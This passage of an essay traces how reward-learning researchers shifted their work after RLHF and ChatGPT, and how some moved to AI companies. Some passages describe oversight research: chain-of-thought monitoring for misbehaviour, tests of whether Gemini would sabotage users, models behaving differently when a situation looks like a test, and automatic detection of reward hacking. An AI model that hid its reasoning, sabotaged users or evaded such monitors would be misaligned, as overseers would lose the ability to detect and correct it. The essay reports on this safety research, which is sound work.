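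Hadfield-Menell had already broadened his programme before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so the release doesn't explain this change. The group lists seven papers for 2022, and it must have written nearly all of them before then. Four are about interpreting neural networks or finding inputs that fool them, and none has assistance games in its title. The methods he had moved to were easy to use on language models.

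His group also helped to organise the older field's main response to RLHF. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a student in the group, and 31 co-authors published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Casper's co-authors included Sadigh, Bıyık, Anca Dragan and several of CHAI's students. Many of them had spent years studying the difficulties of learning a reward from people, so they were well placed to identify the problems with a product that depended on it.

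Sadigh's group at Stanford made a different change, gradually dropping the reward itself from its methods. She had helped introduce comparisons as evidence about a robot's reward, and her group continued this work into 2024, according to ILIAD's *Publications* page. One of the group's 2023 papers presents "preference-based RL without a reward function", and a 2024 paper, which Niekum co-wrote, presents learning from human feedback "without RL". Direct preference optimization had done much the same for language models, and Rafael Rafailov, one of its inventors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

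After that the group turned mostly to large-scale imitation learning. It worked on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, and on shared collections of robot data. It still produced a paper in 2025 on teaching a four-legged robot expressive movements through preferences, but none of its 11 papers dated 2026 has "reward" or "preference" in the title. HoMeR, which teaches a mobile robot to handle objects partly by imitation, is a fair example of the new work. ILIAD still works with robots, and its mission is still to make agents that "safely and reliably interact with people", but it has largely replaced its method.

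### Why they went different ways

A few of these researchers have given their own reasons. In *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, his home page, Fernández Fisac writes that both robots and generative AI still lack strong safety assurances, and that "each may contain the key to the other". In *Scott Niekum*, another profile for the Future of Life Institute, Niekum argues that developers can't expect to fix every problem after a system is finished, because by the time many harms appear it will be too late to change the basic technology. His argument favors developing general techniques before anyone knows which systems will need them, which suits a laboratory that works on both robots and language models. Russell's preference for provable systems would likewise explain why CHAI kept assistance games.

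On his home page, Dylan Hadfield-Menell says that his MIT group now works on interpreting and evaluating modern AI systems, learning from human feedback, and designing ways to oversee AI. He doesn't say why the group's focus changed. Any explanation for his group, and for most other groups, is an inference from what they publish and who funds the work.

Access to robots is the most obvious explanation. A group that has built a laboratory of robot arms and learned to run them has good reason to keep using them. Princeton, Stanford, Utah and Southern California all fit. But Stanford also shows the limit of this explanation, because robots are just as useful for imitation as for reward learning. Owning robots probably kept groups in robotics but had little effect on which ideas they used there. Access to robots doesn't explain Oxford at all, where much of the work on reward learning consisted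 of theorems.

The need for computing power explains only some of what university groups kept and changed. It probably influenced what they did with language models once they had chosen to study them. Testing a finished model, attacking it or writing about policy takes far less computing than training one, and MIT's list includes a lot of such work. In 2024, Brown received an award worth $48,760 from a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. At $2 an hour for each GPU, that would pay for about 24,000 hours, a sixth of what DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning. But robotics research also involved large models, such as OpenVLA, which had 18 authors from several institutions. A group that only wanted to save on computing would be unlikely to have chosen that project.

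Brown's grants are better evidence that funders influence research. His share of one project on surgical robots, funded by a US government agency for health research, is $765,762, so it isn't surprising that he writes about surgery. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research, gave him $171,773 for research and teaching on aligning AI with human values. The US Army has paid for work on teams of people and machines. But the NSF is also paying him $439,425 until 2027 for work on guarantees for learned rewards, so there was money for the old programme too. Researchers also write their own grant proposals, so a grant may reflect what they already wanted to do.

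CHAI had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, and it kept working on assistance games. This fits poorly with the simplest funding explanation, that AI safety charities pulled universities towards language models. If that kind of money came with pressure to switch, CHAI should have felt it more than anyone. However, the figure only covers funding before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what funders have asked for since.

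How easily a group's theory fitted RLHF seems to matter more. Niekum's questions about preferences applied immediately because RLHF learns from preferences, and Yang's constrained objective needed only a reward model and a cost model. Safe exploration, Krause's main subject, fitted much less well because a language model can do little damage during training, so his group's work on language models developed separately from its work on safe exploration. Assistance games had to be substantially reworked before anyone could use them with a chatbot, which may be why Hadfield-Menell's group does so little with them.

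Brown is the exception here. He infers rewards from comparisons, tracks how uncertain those rewards are, and has used this to detect reward hacking automatically. All of that is relevant to RLHF, and he gave talks on RLHF at Marquette University in 2023 and at Utah in 2024, but his group kept publishing on robots. Researchers whose theory applies to language models can move to them easily, but one who has robots, collaborators in surgery and grants for that work may see no reason to.

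The publication lists suggest that what a group works on also depends heavily on individual students. Casper's name is on six of the eight papers that the MIT group lists for 2025, and on four of the seven from 2022. R. Ma is first author of both the group's assistance-game paper and a 2024 paper on inferring goals from dialogue. At Princeton, Kaiqu Liang led both the RLHF paper and an earlier one on robots that use language models to plan. A professor's programme partly reflects what the current students want to work on, and at these universities a whole line of research can rely on one or two of them. It can start when a student arrives and may well stop when that student takes a job elsewhere.

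## Researchers who moved to AI companies

In December 2023, at the start of a talk about modelling people, Dragan announced that after eight years as a professor at Berkeley, she was taking leave to become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said AI was becoming more capable, so "it's time for me to contribute alignment work in industry". DeepMind was building up its safety staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, and she invited anyone interested to get in touch.

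She had not always expected such rapid progress. The Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, an undated profile that lists Berkeley as her only employer, describes her as "highly skeptical" that current progress will lead to general AI "anytime soon". In it, she worried that designers couldn't prevent harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic even with tools built for a narrow purpose.

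In her new job, according to a later biography, Underline's *Anca Dragan*, she leads several teams that work on the safety of DeepMind's current Gemini models and prepare for more capable ones. Part of this work is close to her old research, such as getting models to understand people's preferences and allowing for differences between people's values, but much of it is not, including defending against attacks and preventing catastrophic misuse or accidents. She was still at DeepMind in September 2026, nearly three years into her leave.

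### Where Berkeley's doctoral students went

Dragan is a faculty member at CHAI, whose people page lists the jobs of 15 former doctoral students. It lists a sixteenth, Scott Emmons, as an affiliate.

| Job, from CHAI's page | Left before 2022 | Left in 2022 or later | No date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Sadigh, Fernández Fisac, Hadfield-Menell | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta | Shah | Milli, Dennis, Watkins, Toyer | Emmons |
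| AI safety non-profit | Gates | Hendrycks, Gleave, Chan | Filan |
| Other | Kurutach, Gilbert | – | – |

Three of the seven who left before 2022 are professors, compared with none of the seven who left later. These numbers are too small to show that ChatGPT ended the academic career path. If chance alone had decided which three of these 14 people became professors, all three would have come from the earlier group about one time in ten.

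The list also leaves people out, including Andrea Bajcsy, who finished her Berkeley doctorate in 2022 and builds safety filters at Carnegie Mellon. With her included, one in eight of the later group is a professor. Erdem Bıyık finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2022, spent a year at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher and became a professor in Southern California in 2023. So researchers could still get academic jobs after 2022, at least if they worked on robots.

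The later graduates also had more places to work when they finished than the 2018 graduates did, because FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, all started around 2022. Adam Gleave, who devised the EPIC distance between reward functions, founded FAR AI.

Researchers began moving to companies well before ChatGPT. Rohin Shah finished his PhD in 2020 and went to DeepMind. Of the five departing members CHAI congratulated in 2021, two were becoming assistant professors, one was joining the self-driving car company Cruise, one was joining Google Research, and one was starting a master's degree.

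The page's outdated profiles affect the tally too. It lists Erik Jenner as a current student, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Google DeepMind. The page also lists Beth Barnes, a former intern, at OpenAI, while the same paper lists her at METR. Kurutach's entry still says Cruise, although General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Micah Carroll and Cassidy Laidlaw, who both started in 2020, are also listed as current students, but Jenner's outdated entry makes this poor evidence that either of them is still there.

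Most of the centre's listed doctoral graduates now work outside universities, and about as many went to non-profits as to the big AI companies. This tally can't show what happened at other universities, few of which have such close ties to AI safety organisations.

### Reward learning after the move

Korbak and colleagues' paper is an example of what these researchers work on now. It concerns whether developers can keep reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. Six of the paper's Google DeepMind authors had earlier worked on rewards, assistance or side effects, none of which is its subject: Dragan, Shah, Emmons, Jenner, Victoria Krakovna and David Lindner.

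In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain why they think monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. They agree with critics that this reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but say this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model didn't need to write anything down. On a hard enough task, they argue, the model can't reach the answer without working through the steps in text, so the text has to contain the information a monitor needs. That doesn't guarantee a person can understand it, but so far people usually can, because models learned to write from human text.

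Emmons and Jenner are listed first on the 2025 paper that tested this argument. Emmons's earlier research was closely related to it. He had studied how RLHF goes wrong when an evaluator sees only part of what a system did, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is a way to see more of it. Jenner had worked on potential shaping and distances between reward functions, but that work is of little use for reading a transcript. The older research was about how machines can infer human preferences, while both researchers now study how people can tell what a machine is doing.

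Shah and Farquhar say their team, DeepMind's main group working on existential risk from AI, used to prefer conceptual approaches that might apply to superhuman systems. It avoided Gemini's everyday problems because they took a lot of effort and "seemed poor analogies for future risks". The team now thinks current models are probably similar to the ones that will speed up AI research, so whatever makes Gemini safer has a good chance of working on those later models too. In one project, it concluded that supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, drives Gemini's safety properties.

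The team still works on reward design. Lindner, who studied uncertain rewards at ETH Zurich, and Shah both co-wrote the paper on MONA, the training method that rewards foresight instead of results. Another part of the team studies how much an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions from experiments. It has proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent is highly rational. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, except that the observer recovers the agent's beliefs rather than its goals.

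Alexander Turner changed direction before he joined DeepMind. After a doctorate on impact penalties at Oregon State, he was a research fellow at Berkeley in 2022 and 2023, where he wanted to know how training on a reward produces values inside a network. His example was an agent that learns Pac-Man from changes in the score and must come to hold, somewhere in its network, a rule like "if a ghost is near, move away". In this research he studies reward as a cause of those values and no longer tries to design a better one.

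Smitha Milli's work has stayed closer to reward learning than that of most researchers who moved to companies. Milli co-wrote the 2020 paper that treated almost any human action as a choice that reveals a reward, and went to Meta in 2022 or later. According to CHAI's page, Milli's work there includes measuring how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect people and designing objectives that would improve those effects. A recommender with a badly chosen objective is an old example of reward misspecification, and Meta runs some of the largest recommenders.

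Sam Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team. Olivia Watkins, who studied ways for people to supervise and guide agents, also joined OpenAI. Michael Dennis is at Google DeepMind. He is known for building training environments automatically, which is reinforcement learning but doesn't involve inferring anyone's reward.

Joshua Achiam continued his academic work on constrained reinforcement learning at OpenAI for a while, then moved away from it. As a Berkeley student he was first author of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced an algorithm for constrained MDPs. The algorithm changes the policy in small steps and estimates how each step will affect reward and cost, so that the cost stays near its budget throughout training and not only at the end. At OpenAI he helped build Safety Gym, a benchmark for such algorithms. In 2024 the company made him head of mission alignment,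 a job that concerned the conduct of the whole company more than any algorithm.

The Stanford students who worked on learning from preferences had the easiest transition, since companies were already training models on preferences. Rafael Rafailov, who co-invented direct preference optimization, went to Thinking Machines Lab, and his co-inventor Eric Mitchell went to OpenAI. They could continue similar research on much larger models.

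Companies look for these skills. In June 2026 DeepMind (2026) advertised for a senior scientist to work on Gemini's safety training, preferably with five years' experience in safety and alignment, including RLHF and reward modelling. It also wanted five years' experience of taking research from hypothesis to product. In a similar advertisement, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), Google preferred people who had spent three years shipping post-training based on reinforcement learning or something equivalent. Researchers who had only proved theorems about identifiability would not meet these preferences.

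### The case for going

The best argument for joining a company is that some safety work can only be done there. Shah and Farquhar's team tests whether Gemini would sabotage its users. It uses situations taken from real deployments because models sometimes behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The team also helped install probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to catch misuse of the public product. With Google's security staff, it monitors AI agents that work inside the company. A university group could invent any of these techniques, but it has no deployed frontier model to use them on.

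The researchers' influence is harder to measure. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin introduced Shah as one of the more influential people, perhaps even one of the more "powerful", to have come out of the AI safety community. Shah and Farquhar say the company's safety framework led Google to prepare protections well before it needed them, and that Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. They are assessing their own work, however, and the company wrote the framework itself and can change it.

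Google's advertisement offered $262,000 to $365,000 a year plus equity. The lower figure is about 60% of the NSF award that funds Daniel Brown's research on learned rewards at Utah over several years.

### The case against

A professor who leaves also stops training new researchers, or trains far fewer. According to her biography, Dragan is proudest of her former students, several of whom now run their own university groups. If she had moved in 2016 instead of 2023, some of those groups might not exist. None of the six CHAI students who started in autumn 2023 or later names her as an adviser, although three of them name no Berkeley adviser.

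Companies replace some of this supervision. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside research that their team advised on over two years, more than most professors could manage. But advising on a project is a smaller commitment than supervising a doctorate, and the company can stop advising whenever its priorities change.

Company researchers also publish less of what they find. Shah and Farquhar list dozens of papers, but most of their recent experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge, are unpublished. Most of their work on protections against severe risks is also unpublished. Companies can have good reasons not to publish, since a description of a safeguard may help someone get around it, but outsiders then can't check the work.

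It is less clear whether employees can criticise the industry freely. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on the *Financial Times*, describes an essay that Shah and Dragan published in September 2026 through a new DeepMind institute. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, that competition could weaken companies' incentive to do better, and that regulation could help. This was public criticism, and their support for regulation went further than many employers would like, but their main target was a competitor's product. They also argued that companies could keep building more capable models as long as they designed them to be transparent, a view that suits DeepMind because it intends to keep building them.

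Some of their colleagues no longer found that acceptable. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from DeepMind that month. Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (Reuters, 2026) reported a former employee's warning that time to prevent such an outcome could be running out.

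In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended the same decision to others in a post called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Fifteen months earlier he had co-authored the paper on chain of thought with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Shah and Farquhar had taken the opposite view in July. They argued that if Gemini models will soon be doing AI research, it is important to align those particular models, and that their team does this by working closely with the people who build them. This implies that leaving becomes a worse choice as the danger gets closer.

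Dragan joined DeepMind because AI was progressing rapidly, and Chughtai quit partly for the same reason. So the two sides mostly agree about how fast AI is improving, but they disagree about whether a safety researcher's presence changes what a company does. Staying is right if that presence makes each model safer and the company would have released the model anyway, but leaving is right if it mainly makes the company look responsible, or improves its products and so speeds up the AI race.

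The second possibility is a particular problem for people who know about reward learning, because their methods improve products, as RLHF did. More accurate reward models will probably make a chatbot both safer and easier to sell. Monitoring has less of this problem, since a monitor that catches an agent's sabotage doesn't make the agent much more capable. That makes monitoring easier to defend, and several of the DeepMind researchers ended up working on it.

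### Part-time arrangements and returns

Some researchers work with companies while keeping their university posts. Scott Niekum is an associate professor at UMass Amherst and an Amazon Scholar. His paper with Chittepu and colleagues on choosing safe answers while a model generates text includes a statement that the work took place at the university and isn't associated with Amazon. Dragan advised the self-driving car company Waymo for years while she was a professor.

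Some people have also moved from companies to universities. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and then returned to Berkeley. Jaime Fernández Fisac was a research scientist at Waymo before he started his group at Princeton. Michelle Li worked on reward learning and simulation at Waymo for two years, then began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. Others left OpenAI for non-profits. Barnes went to METR, and Rosie Campbell, once CHAI's assistant director, went to Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare.

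The researchers who went to universities came from a car company or from OpenAI in 2017, when it was much smaller, so their cases are weak evidence about how easily someone could now leave a frontier language-model team for a professorship. Dragan would find it easier than most because she is on leave from her post at Berkeley.
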